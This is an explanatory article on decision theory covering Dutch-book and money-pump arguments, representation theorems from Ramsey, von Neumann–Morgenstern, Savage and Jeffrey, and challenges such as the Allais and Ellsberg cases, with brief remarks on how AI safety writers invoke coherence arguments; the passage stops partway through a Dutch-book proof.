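# Dutch-book and money-pump arguments, and how they relate to representation theorems for preferences

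## Preferences, degrees of belief and expected utility

Dutch-book arguments and money-pump arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how the choices of an agent (anything capable of deliberation and action, usually a person) should fit its beliefs and values. Both aim to show that an agent who breaks certain rules will, in some circumstances, accept a loss it could have avoided. Dutch-book arguments use bets and concern rules for belief, while money-pump arguments use trades and concern rules for preference. Representation theorems also belong to decision theory and involve many of the same rules, but they are purely mathematical. Each shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy a list of axioms, numbers can describe the agent as maximising a quantity called expected utility.

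Both lines of thought go back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", he proposed axioms of the second sort but did not fully prove what follows from them. He also remarked in passing that a bettor could take advantage of someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. More recently, writers on AI safety have drawn on both lines of thought to argue that advanced AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers.

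These rules do not restrict an agent's goals. A person who wants only bottle caps breaks none of them, as long as her preferences are consistent.

### Preference

A preference is a comparison. To prefer tea to coffee is to find tea more desirable or choiceworthy than coffee, which implies nothing about how good either one is. The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≽ Y, when it finds X at least as preferable as Y. Strict preference and indifference are defined in terms of weak preference. The agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and it is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X both hold.

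If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap between X and Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a plausible case in which one option is that two more people in the world learn to read and the other is that two more people live to sixty. Many people have no view about which is better, which is different from thinking the two exactly equal. Someone who thought them exactly equal would prefer whichever one was slightly improved, whereas someone with a gap could add a free dictionary to the literacy option and still have no preference. The axiom of completeness, which most representation theorems include, rules out such gaps.

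Whether an agent's preferences have gaps depends partly on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, a preference is just a disposition to choose. An agent that has to choose will choose something, so completeness holds automatically. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person can pick one of two options without having judged it at least as good as the other. Some of the dispute over whether incomplete preferences are a defect arises from this difference.

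### From utilities to expected utilities

Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory needs a measure of belief as well. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A lottery is a probability distribution over possible outcomes, such as a ticket with a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. In a casino, the design of the game fixes the chances. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has only weather statistics and her own confidence that they apply that day, so she has to use her credences as the probabilities.

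A utility is a number assigned to an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It is not an amount of money. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated the difference in 1738 with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper cannot, although its average payout is 10,000 ducats for both. Utility also need not measure pleasure or self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the theory allows someone to prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, or even to prefer another person's survival to his own.

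The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The same entry works through a walker's decision whether to carry an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. She gives utility 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet.

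| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

Expected utility theory is the rule that one should choose the option with the highest total, so she takes the umbrella.

The result depends on more than the order of the utilities. Suppose a second walker assigns 8, 4 and 2 to the same three outcomes. He ranks them as she does, but for him leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has an expected utility of 4, so he should leave it. Unless something fixes the differences between the utilities, the result is arbitrary.

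Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure utility. If a person prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok gets 0.75 if we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, and 4 if we assign them 1 and 5. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but her preferences fix the relative distances between the outcomes. Utility is therefore said to be unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that replacing U with aU + b, for any positive a, leaves every comparison of expected utilities unchanged.

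This also explains why the two walkers choose differently when the chance of dry weather is 0.4. The first places carrying the umbrella halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so she would go without it only if that chance were above 1/2. The second places it a third of the way from worst to best, so a chance above 1/3 is enough.

### Two strategies of argument

One way to argue that people should maximize expected utility, and that their credences should behave like probabilities, starts with axioms about preference. These are conditions that look reasonable, such as transitivity (if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z). The theorist then proves that any agent who meets them all has a utility function on which the agent prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem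 takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, while in the theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, the preferences determine the probabilities as well. If an agent violates an axiom, it follows only that no numerical description of this kind fits the agent, not that the agent will lose money. The theorems also give a reader who doubts an axiom no reason to accept it.

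The other strategy is to start with a bad result and argue back to a rule. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives a small example. Somebody pays $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains today, and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. Exactly one bet will pay, so he has spent $1.10 to collect $1. If his credences were 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, he would have considered each price fair. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable given the agent's credences, that together lose money whatever happens. The argument is that the loss comes from the credences, which add up to 1.1 where the laws of probability require 1, so one ought to obey those laws. Money-pump arguments apply the same reasoning to preferences. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff will pay a little for each swap until she is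 back to her original ticket and has lost the fees. This strategy is open to different objections. The traveller might foresee the later trades and decline the first one, and the bettor might never meet a bookmaker able to exploit him.

### What "coherent" means

The literature uses the word "coherent" for at least three properties, often without warning:

- Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms. None is below 0, a tautology gets 1, and for two propositions that cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of the credences in each.
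- Preferences are coherent when they obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
- An agent is coherent when it is immune to sure loss, meaning that no set of bets or sequence of trades, each acceptable to it, would leave it worse off whatever happened.

Some of the confusion is understandable. In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief incoherent if they were open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He also identified degrees of belief with the odds at which a person would bet. For betting odds, there is a theorem that any violation of the probability axioms makes a Dutch book possible, and a converse theorem that obeying the axioms makes one impossible, given some restrictions on which bets count. Immunity to Dutch books is therefore equivalent to obeying the axioms in that setting, which is why "coherent" became shorthand for obeying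 them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on Dutch books.

In other cases, an agent can have one of these properties without another. The traveller with circular preferences may have coherent credences about the weather in all three cities. A man whose credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.1 loses nothing if he never bets, because the theorem's "sure loss" occurs only if somebody places and settles the bets. Immunity therefore concerns which bets someone could construct against an agent, so an agent can lack it without ever losing money.

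The third separation, between violating an axiom of expected utility (by having preferential gaps, for example) and being exposed to loss, is contentious. AI safety writers have often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that agents who violate the axioms do expose themselves to loss. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) takes the phrase to mean theorems on which an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility, and he argues that no such theorems exist. (A dominated strategy is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.) The dispute is over whether anyone has proved that violating the axioms exposes an agent to loss. It does not affect von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which makes no claim about avoiding loss.

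### Ought, as if, and will

People can also use the same mathematics to make quite different kinds of claims, and evidence against one claim may be irrelevant to another.

Philosophers mostly treat expected utility theory as a claim about how an agent ought to choose. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the theory's rivals, describes it in this sense as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing well given one's ends. Experiments in which people fail to maximise expected utility do not refute the theory, just as arithmetic mistakes do not refute arithmetic. But a case in which violating an axiom looks perfectly sensible is evidence against it, and the choice between literacy and longer life may be such a case.

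A representation theorem by itself shows only that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as if it maximised expected utility. The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* says explicitly that such an agent need not calculate expected utilities or even have the concept. If someone always takes tea over coffee and coffee over water, an observer can assign the drinks 3, 2 and 1 and correctly describe her as choosing the highest number available, even if she never thinks about numbers when she chooses.

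Writers disagree about how much such a description reveals about the agent's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility reports an objection from several philosophers that an agent who fits this description also fits others, in which its degrees of belief violate the probability axioms and it does not maximise expected utility. One can change the degrees of belief and then adjust the rule that combines them with utilities so that the preferences stay exactly the same. Anyone who wants to conclude that the agent really has the degrees of belief and utilities in the original description therefore needs a further premise, which the entry calls the Reality Condition. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a "mentalistic" reading, usual among philosophers, on which degrees of belief and utilities are psychologically real, with a "behaviouristic"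 one, usual among economists, on which they merely represent preferences. He finds the mentalistic reading better for describing how agents actually decide, but prefers the behaviouristic one for normative purposes.

The argument about AI depends on the prediction that advanced systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a defence of the expected-utility framework written with AI in mind, begins by asking why an artificial intelligence would care which formalism is popular in universities. The question is fair, because neither of the weaker claims answers it. Even if an agent ought to satisfy the axioms, it may not, and humans are capable agents who often don't. Nor does the fact that a system could be described as a maximiser if it satisfied the axioms give any reason to expect that it satisfies them. The prediction requires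 some process, whether design, training, competition or self-correction by the system, that finds and removes violations. If a violation makes the system lose resources, such a process has something to detect and correct, which is why the AI argument relies on sure loss even when its proponents cite representation theorems.

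## Representation theorems: from axioms to expected utility

An argument from axioms can be no more convincing than the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted this, and in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* they wanted each axiom to have "an immediate intuitive meaning by which its appropriateness may be judged directly". A reader who finds all the axioms obvious and follows the proof has to accept the conclusion, even if she had no opinion about expected utility beforehand. According to *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, representation theorems provide the most compelling arguments for the rule that rational choices maximise expected utility.

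### Ramsey's method of measurement

Ramsey wanted to measure beliefs, and he did not trust introspection because people often feel hardly anything about the things they are surest of. He proposed to measure a belief by how far someone will act on it, but actions also depend on desires. A man who turns down a bet on rain may doubt that it will rain, or he may not care for the prize. "Truth and Probability", published in 1931 after Ramsey's death, describes a way to separate belief from desire.

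Suppose a violinist would most like an orchestra post, would settle for a teaching post, and would least like to have no work. The method begins with a proposition whose truth does not matter to her for its own sake, such as that a certain coin landed heads. Ramsey called such propositions "ethically neutral". One ticket gives her the orchestra post if heads and no work if tails, and a second ticket reverses the prizes. Since she prefers the orchestra post to no work, if she is indifferent between the tickets, her credence in heads must be 1/2, and this inference requires no assumptions about coins.

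The coin can now measure distances between utilities. Suppose she is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails". Since heads and tails count equally with her, A must exceed B in utility by exactly as much as C exceeds D. Enough comparisons of this kind produce a scale, and the scale makes it possible to measure every other credence. If some outcome lies at 0.3 on a scale from no work (0) to the orchestra post (1), and she is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a ticket that gives her the orchestra post if it rains tomorrow and no work otherwise, her credence in rain is 0.3. In general, if she is indifferent between α for certain and "β if p, γ if not", then

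credence in p = (U(α) − U(γ)) / (U(β) − U(γ)).

Ramsey gives the example of a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the way but sees someone in a field whom he could ask. How far he will walk to ask depends on how sure he is. If arriving by the right road has utility 10 for him and arriving by the wrong road has utility 0, and he will accept a detour with a disutility of at most 2, his credence that he has chosen correctly is 0.8.

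Given Ramsey's axioms about preference, credences measured this way obey the laws of probability. Ramsey wrote that if someone's credences broke those laws, his choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered to him, which would be absurd. He then remarked, in a single sentence, that such a person could be taken advantage of, but the derivation does not use this remark.

In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls Ramsey's representation theorem "somewhat incomplete" and develops a new one that doesn't require ethically neutral propositions.

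### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern set themselves an easier problem by taking probabilities as given. They published their axioms in 1944 and the proof in the second edition of the book, in 1947. Textbooks now usually state four axioms, for any lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: L ≽ M, or M ≽ L, or both. The violinist may find a teaching post in Leeds exactly as good as one in Oslo, but she cannot lack a view on the matter.
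- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. If the orchestra post is at least as good to her as the teaching post, and the teaching post at least as good as no work, then the orchestra post is at least as good as no work.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability p at which she is indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Some gamble between the orchestra post and no work is exactly as good to her as a secure teaching post.
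- Independence: for any probability p above 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. If she prefers the teaching post to a travel grant, she also prefers a coin toss for the teaching post to a coin toss for the grant, provided that tails brings the same thing in both cases.

Continuity seems least plausible when one of the outcomes is terrible. Most people prefer two pounds to one pound, and one pound to death, so continuity implies that they would accept some risk of death for the extra pound. The usual reply is that people do accept such risks, for example by crossing a busy road to a cheaper shop.

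The argument for independence is that the shared part of the two lotteries cannot matter. If the coin lands tails, the violinist's choice makes no difference, and if it lands heads, she gets the prize she prefers. A similar principle for ordinary goods would be false. A diner can prefer red wine to white and still want white with fish, because he will have the wine and the fish together. But nobody gets both branches of a lottery, so what happens on tails seems unable to make the heads prize better or worse.

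The theorem also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries is identical to the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. It therefore cannot represent the preferences of someone who enjoys or dislikes the second draw itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that they could not fit a specific utility of gambling into their system without contradiction.

The proof constructs the utility function. With finitely many outcomes, the agent can rank them from worst to best by completeness and transitivity. We assign the best utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, each outcome in between has some probability q at which she is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. That q is the outcome's utility. By independence, we can then replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble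 without changing the lottery's place in her ranking. The result is a lottery between only the best and worst outcomes. Its chance of the best outcome is the sum of each original outcome's probability multiplied by its utility, which is the original lottery's expected utility. Independence also implies that of two such gambles she prefers the one with the higher chance of the best outcome, so she ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

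Suppose the violinist is indifferent between the teaching post and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the orchestra post and a 0.3 chance of no work. The teaching post then has utility 0.7. Now offer her two tickets. The first gives a 0.6 chance of the teaching post and the second a 0.45 chance of the orchestra post, each with no work otherwise. She can exchange the teaching post in the first ticket for its matching gamble, which makes the ticket equivalent to a 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 chance of the orchestra post. The second ticket offers 0.45, so she will take the second. We can thus use one measured indifference to predict a choice she has never faced. If she takes the first ticket instead, her preferences break at least one axiom.

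Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function satisfies all four axioms. Together, the two directions of the theorem mean that nobody can reject expected utility as an account of rational preference over lotteries without rejecting an axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the quantity whose mathematical expectation it is legitimate to take. They did not think they had discovered a quantity in the mind.

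Because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that the violinist values the teaching post 0.7 times as much as the orchestra post. On a scale from −10 to 10, the teaching post would still lie 70% of the way up, but the ratio would be 4 to 10. We also can't compare her utilities with those of a second violinist who gives the same answers, because nothing in either person's preferences links their two scales. But if we squared her utilities, expected utility would no longer agree with her indifference, because the teaching post would drop to 0.49 while its matching gamble stayed at 0.7.

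### Savage: probabilities from choices

In most decisions, the probabilities are not given. Savage's theorem, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), covers these cases by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences, as Ramsey had set out to do. It uses three basic notions. States are the ways the world might be, and the agent does not know which is actual. Outcomes are the things that matter to her. An act assigns an outcome to every state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten.

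| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage's first axiom requires the cook's preferences over the rows to be complete and transitive. The second, usually called the sure-thing principle, plays the same role as independence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If two acts have the same outcome in some of the states, the preference between them must depend only on their outcomes in the remaining states. Savage motivated it with the example of a businessman considering a property purchase shortly before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat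 would, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

We can find the cook's credence that the egg is rotten by offering her a prize of £100 and letting her choose between receiving it if the egg is rotten and receiving it if a coin lands heads. If she chooses the coin, Savage takes her to think heads more probable. The inference would fail if her choice changed with the prize, so another of his axioms requires her to make the same choice when the prize is a holiday. He also requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state.

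These choices only put events in order of probability. To get numbers, Savage divides the states into small, equally probable parts. Suppose she is indifferent about which of the eight possible sequences of three coin tosses her prize depends on. If she would rather bet on the egg being rotten than on any one sequence, but would rather bet on any two sequences than on the egg, her credence that the egg is rotten lies between 1/8 and 1/4. Ten tosses give 1,024 sequences and fix it to within a thousandth. Savage's sixth axiom implies that the division can go on without end, and then exactly one probability function fits all her choices between bets. Given those probabilities, every act amounts to a lottery, and the utilities follow much as before, unique except for the scale and zero point.

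### Rationality axioms and structural axioms

A cook who recognises only two states, a good egg and a rotten one, violates Savage's sixth axiom, which no finite set of states can satisfy, yet there is nothing wrong with her preferences. Decision theorists therefore distinguish axioms of rationality, such as transitivity, which are supposed to be requirements on how preferences fit together, from structural axioms, which provide enough options or states for the proof to work. Fishburn, in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of the theories developed up to 1980, emphasises the interplay between realistic decision problems and structural axioms that make the mathematics easier.

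Savage also makes the structural assumption that every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, including one that gives the cook a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. She could never perform that act, but completeness requires her to rank it against throwing the egg away.

Writers disagree about whether completeness itself belongs with the axioms of rationality. Many hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that rationality constrains the judgements people make without obliging them to make one about every pair of options. Following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists make the weaker demand that preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that the agent could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms. The same move helps the cook with two states, who could add some coin tosses to her picture of the world. But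 the theorem then describes preferences she could come to have, and there may be many ways to fill the gaps. (Other theorems represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions.)

Jeffrey's own theory avoids the impossible acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. Accordingly, one axiom requires that if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" ranks no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. News that the violinist has got either the orchestra post or the teaching post cannot please her more than news of the orchestra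 post would. The theory also needs the structural axiom that every proposition the agent does not rule out divides endlessly into more specific ones.

In Bolker and Jeffrey's theory, preferences no longer fix a single probability function. Suppose that the violinist gives credence 1/2 to getting the orchestra post, with desirability 1 if she gets it and −1 if she does not, for an average of 0. A credence of 3/4, with desirabilities of 2/3 and −2, also averages 0 and gives the same preference order. If her desirabilities are bounded, a change of this kind can be made across the entire set of propositions. Steele and Stefánsson (2015), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, attribute to Villegas the result that, on the infinitely divisible domain that Bolker and Jeffrey use, two probability functions are identical if they rank all propositions in the same order, from less to more probable. A theory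 that started from judgements of comparative probability as well as from preferences would therefore fix a single probability function.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known challenge to independence, and he put it to Savage at a conference in Paris in 1952. There are two choices to make, here with the amounts that Savage used:

- Option 1 is $500,000 for certain. Option 2 is a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
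- Option 3 is an 11% chance of $500,000 and an 89% chance of nothing. Option 4 is a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and a 90% chance of nothing.

Many people choose options 1 and 4. In the first choice they do not want to risk a fortune they could have for certain, and in the second they will probably get nothing anyway and would rather have the larger prize. Each choice looks sensible, but no utility function allows both. Preferring option 1 to option 2 means that

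U($500,000) > 0.1 × U($2,500,000) + 0.89 × U($500,000) + 0.01 × U($0),

and if we subtract 0.89 × U($500,000) from both sides, 0.11 × U($500,000) must exceed 0.1 × U($2,500,000) + 0.01 × U($0). Preferring option 4 to option 3 requires exactly the reverse. Ordinary caution about money cannot explain the pattern either. Expected utility theory accommodates caution by letting each extra dollar add less utility, and the algebra holds whatever utilities the three amounts have.

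Savage admitted that his own first reaction was to choose options 1 and 4. He then rewrote the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Option 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Option 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Option 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both options. In the other two columns, option 1 is identical to option 3, and option 2 is identical to option 4. After seeing the choices this way, Savage decided that he preferred option 3 to option 4, and wrote that he had corrected an error by changing his mind.

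His response shows that independence can survive a conflict with someone's first reaction, and even overturn that reaction, but not that everyone who thinks the matter through will agree. Someone can study the table and answer that certainty is a property of the whole row, which is lost when the options are compared column by column. She cares that Option 1 is the only option in which every ticket wins something.

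The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended an exact version of this position, in which a risk-averse agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. Suppose that $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000 have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and that the agent weights each improvement by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. Option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent chooses option 1, the certain money. Option 3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and option 4 is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent chooses option 4. These choices violate independence even though they follow a consistent rule.

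A different response keeps the axiom and redescribes the outcomes. Regret makes ending up with nothing worse if you turned down a certain half-million, and if we count that as a separate outcome, the contradiction disappears. This is reasonable when the regret is real, but the same method can rescue any pattern of choice. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make the point with everyday cases. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. One could suppose that they get special satisfaction from the grocery bargain. But if we count every habit and impulse as part of utility, then utility is whatever is left of preference after we take out belief, and the claim that people maximise it is trivial.

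Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described a case in which Savage's method of deriving probabilities fails. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". By Savage's method, the first preference implies that they think black is less probable than red, and the second implies the opposite, so no probability function fits both. Together, the preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if yellow is drawn. People who choose this way seem to be avoiding bets with unknown chances, and a single number for each credence cannot express that motive.

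Violations are common in experiments too. Meacham and Weisberg's survey of the evidence includes Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 finding that subjects consistently show versions of Allais's pattern, and work by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people's preferences reversed in ways that violate transitivity. On their own, these results count against expected utility only as a psychological theory. But the argument from axioms relies on independence seeming right, so it matters whether people still want to choose options 1 and 4 after someone explains the conflict to them. If they do, their intuition about the choices conflicts with the intuition behind independence, and the theorem gives no reason to favor either. Defenders who want an independent reason for the axiom often appeal to the losses a violator might suffer, as money-pump arguments do.

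### Does the representation describe the agent?

Meacham and Weisberg argue that someone can satisfy every axiom without having the probabilities and utilities that the theorem assigns to her. They compare reading these into her mind to concluding that a bank machine is a human teller because it can be represented as one with a tireless work ethic. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain action would endanger her, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so the theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe him.

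In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda discussed the earlier objection about rival descriptions. Meacham and Weisberg illustrated it with a function that turns each probability p below 1 into 1/(1 − p) − 2. For the walker with the umbrella, whose credence in rain was 0.6, the degree of belief in rain becomes 0.5 and in no rain −1/3, while impossible propositions get −1 and certain ones infinity. These numbers break all the probability axioms, but they are in the same order as the originals. If she decides by a rule that first converts them back and then takes the average, she will make the same choices. The theorem proves that only one *probability* function fits her preferences, but it does not rule out functions that aren't probabilities.

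Without Savage's assumption that outcomes have the same utility in every state, another kind of rival representation is possible. A market trader, for example, might be indifferent between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. By Savage's method, his credence in rain is 1/2. But if he earns nothing on wet days, money might be worth twice as much to him then, in which case his credence in rain is only 1/3, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Both descriptions use genuine probabilities and have him maximising expected utility, so we cannot tell from his choices between these bets which is true.

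The argument for probabilistic credences therefore depends on the Reality Condition, or on a close variant that David Christensen calls Representation Accuracy. Meacham and Weisberg argue that there is no good way to understand this premise. If it is an empirical claim, it is about people whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, and hardly anyone's do, so there is no evidence about what such people would believe. If it defines "degree of belief" as the number in the theorem, the norm is empty, because everyone who has degrees of belief in that sense already maximises expected utility, and the norm doesn't apply to anyone else.

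The most popular reply is to drop the claim about minds and say only that rational agents act *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the theorem then adds nothing to the argument, because acting as if one maximised expected utility is just satisfying the axioms, and the argument assumed from the start that one ought to do that. This seems right as a point about justification. The as-if claim also leaves some odd behaviour uncriticised. In another of their examples, drinking the whisky in front of him has the highest expected utility for Jones, but he may pour it down the sink without breaking any rule, provided that his preferences are those of some possible puritan. The as-if claim is still useful for prediction, since an observer can calculate many preferences from a few measured ones, as with the violinist. The observer's forecasts about Holmes would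 be as good after the blow to his head as before it.

Others deny that the Holmes case is possible. If beliefs and desires are just the states that make the best sense of a person's choices, Holmes's cannot change completely while all his preferences stay the same. But beliefs and desires also affect emotions such as anger and fear, and other states can interfere with their effect on choice. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. An account that infers beliefs from choices alone will be wrong about these people unless it allows for such interference, and then their choices no longer settle what they believe.

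Christensen tries to replace Representation Accuracy with the norm that if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. Someone's preferences can then fail to match their beliefs, as Holmes's do, though they ought to match. But the norm only concerns which of two propositions you are more confident of, so any function that puts the propositions in the same order as the probabilities also satisfies it, including the function with the negative degrees of belief.

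Zynda responds by accepting that degrees of belief have only an order. It can be a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it 0.5 more likely. Such beliefs cannot obey the probability axioms, which concern numbers, but they can obey de Finetti's comparative versions. One of these requires that if A is more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C". These axioms exclude some rival theories of belief. Meacham and Weisberg object that Zynda's view discards too much, because an order alone cannot record how much more confident someone is in one claim than in another. If you could stake a prize on either 2 + 2 = 4 or George W. Bush being an alien, you would choose at once. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one would take some thought. Presumably the gap in confidence is enormous in the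 first case and tiny in the second.

They also doubt whether a preference theorem is the right way to support even the comparative axioms. A persuasive argument needs premises more plausible than its conclusion, and they find de Finetti's axioms more plausible than the preference axioms from which the argument would derive them.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, proposes to reverse the order of the argument by starting from probabilities and using them to work out what an agent ought to prefer. He would establish the probabilities in the way James Joyce did in 1998, by arguing that credences should obey the probability axioms because this brings them closer to the truth. Joyce's argument doesn't mention preferences or choices.

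## Dutch books: the case that degrees of belief must be probabilities

In the 1930s, long before Joyce, de Finetti argued for the probability axioms without using axioms about preference. He derived them from bets, identifying credences with betting odds. When a person puts a value of $0.60 on a contract that pays $1 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.6. She will buy the contract at that price, and she will also sell it, taking $0.60 now and paying $1 if it rains.

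If her credence in no rain is also 0.6, a bookmaker can sell her both contracts for $1.20, and she gets back $1 whether or not it rains. If her credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both contracts from her for $0.80 and collect $1. She is safe from both tricks only if her two credences add up to 1.

Lehman (1955), in *On Confirmation and Rational Betting*, reported that bookmakers themselves used "dutch book" for a losing book of this kind, which they have to avoid to stay in business. Nobody is sure why it is called Dutch. Alan Hájek, in his survey *Dutch Book Arguments*, mentions a story about canny 17th-century Dutch merchants but finds it speculative. At a racetrack the bookmaker posts the odds, so he is the one at risk. Philosophers usually reverse the roles and imagine a clever bookmaker exploiting somebody else's prices.

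### The theorem

The Dutch book theorem is that if someone's betting prices break the probability axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which she loses whatever happens. The proof goes through the axioms one at a time, using contracts that pay $1 if they win and nothing otherwise.

No credence may be below 0. If her price for a contract is −$0.10, she will pay someone $0.10 to take it, and she may then owe that person another $1.

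A tautology must get credence 1. If she prices a contract on "it will rain or it won't" at $0.90, the bookmaker buys it from her and collects $1. If she prices it at $1.10, he sells it to her and pays out only $1.

The remaining axiom, additivity, requires the credence that at least one of two incompatible propositions is true to equal the sum of the credences in each. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, illustrates a violation with a bookmaker who sets a price of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins a race, and the same price on a matching contract for Molly. But he sets a price of four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces and sell him the joint contract for four. If either horse wins, she receives a pound and owes a pound. If neither wins, no payment is due. She keeps two ounces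 in every case, and can use them to start again.

In general, let p and q be an agent's prices for contracts on A and on B, which cannot both be true, and let r be her price for a contract on "A or B". Suppose r is greater than p + q. She will sell the separate contracts and buy the joint one, with these results:

| | Sells contract on A | Sells contract on B | Buys contract on "A or B" | Total |
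|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | p − 1 | q | 1 − r | p + q − r |
| B is true | p | q − 1 | 1 − r | p + q − r |
| Neither is true | p | q | −r | p + q − r |

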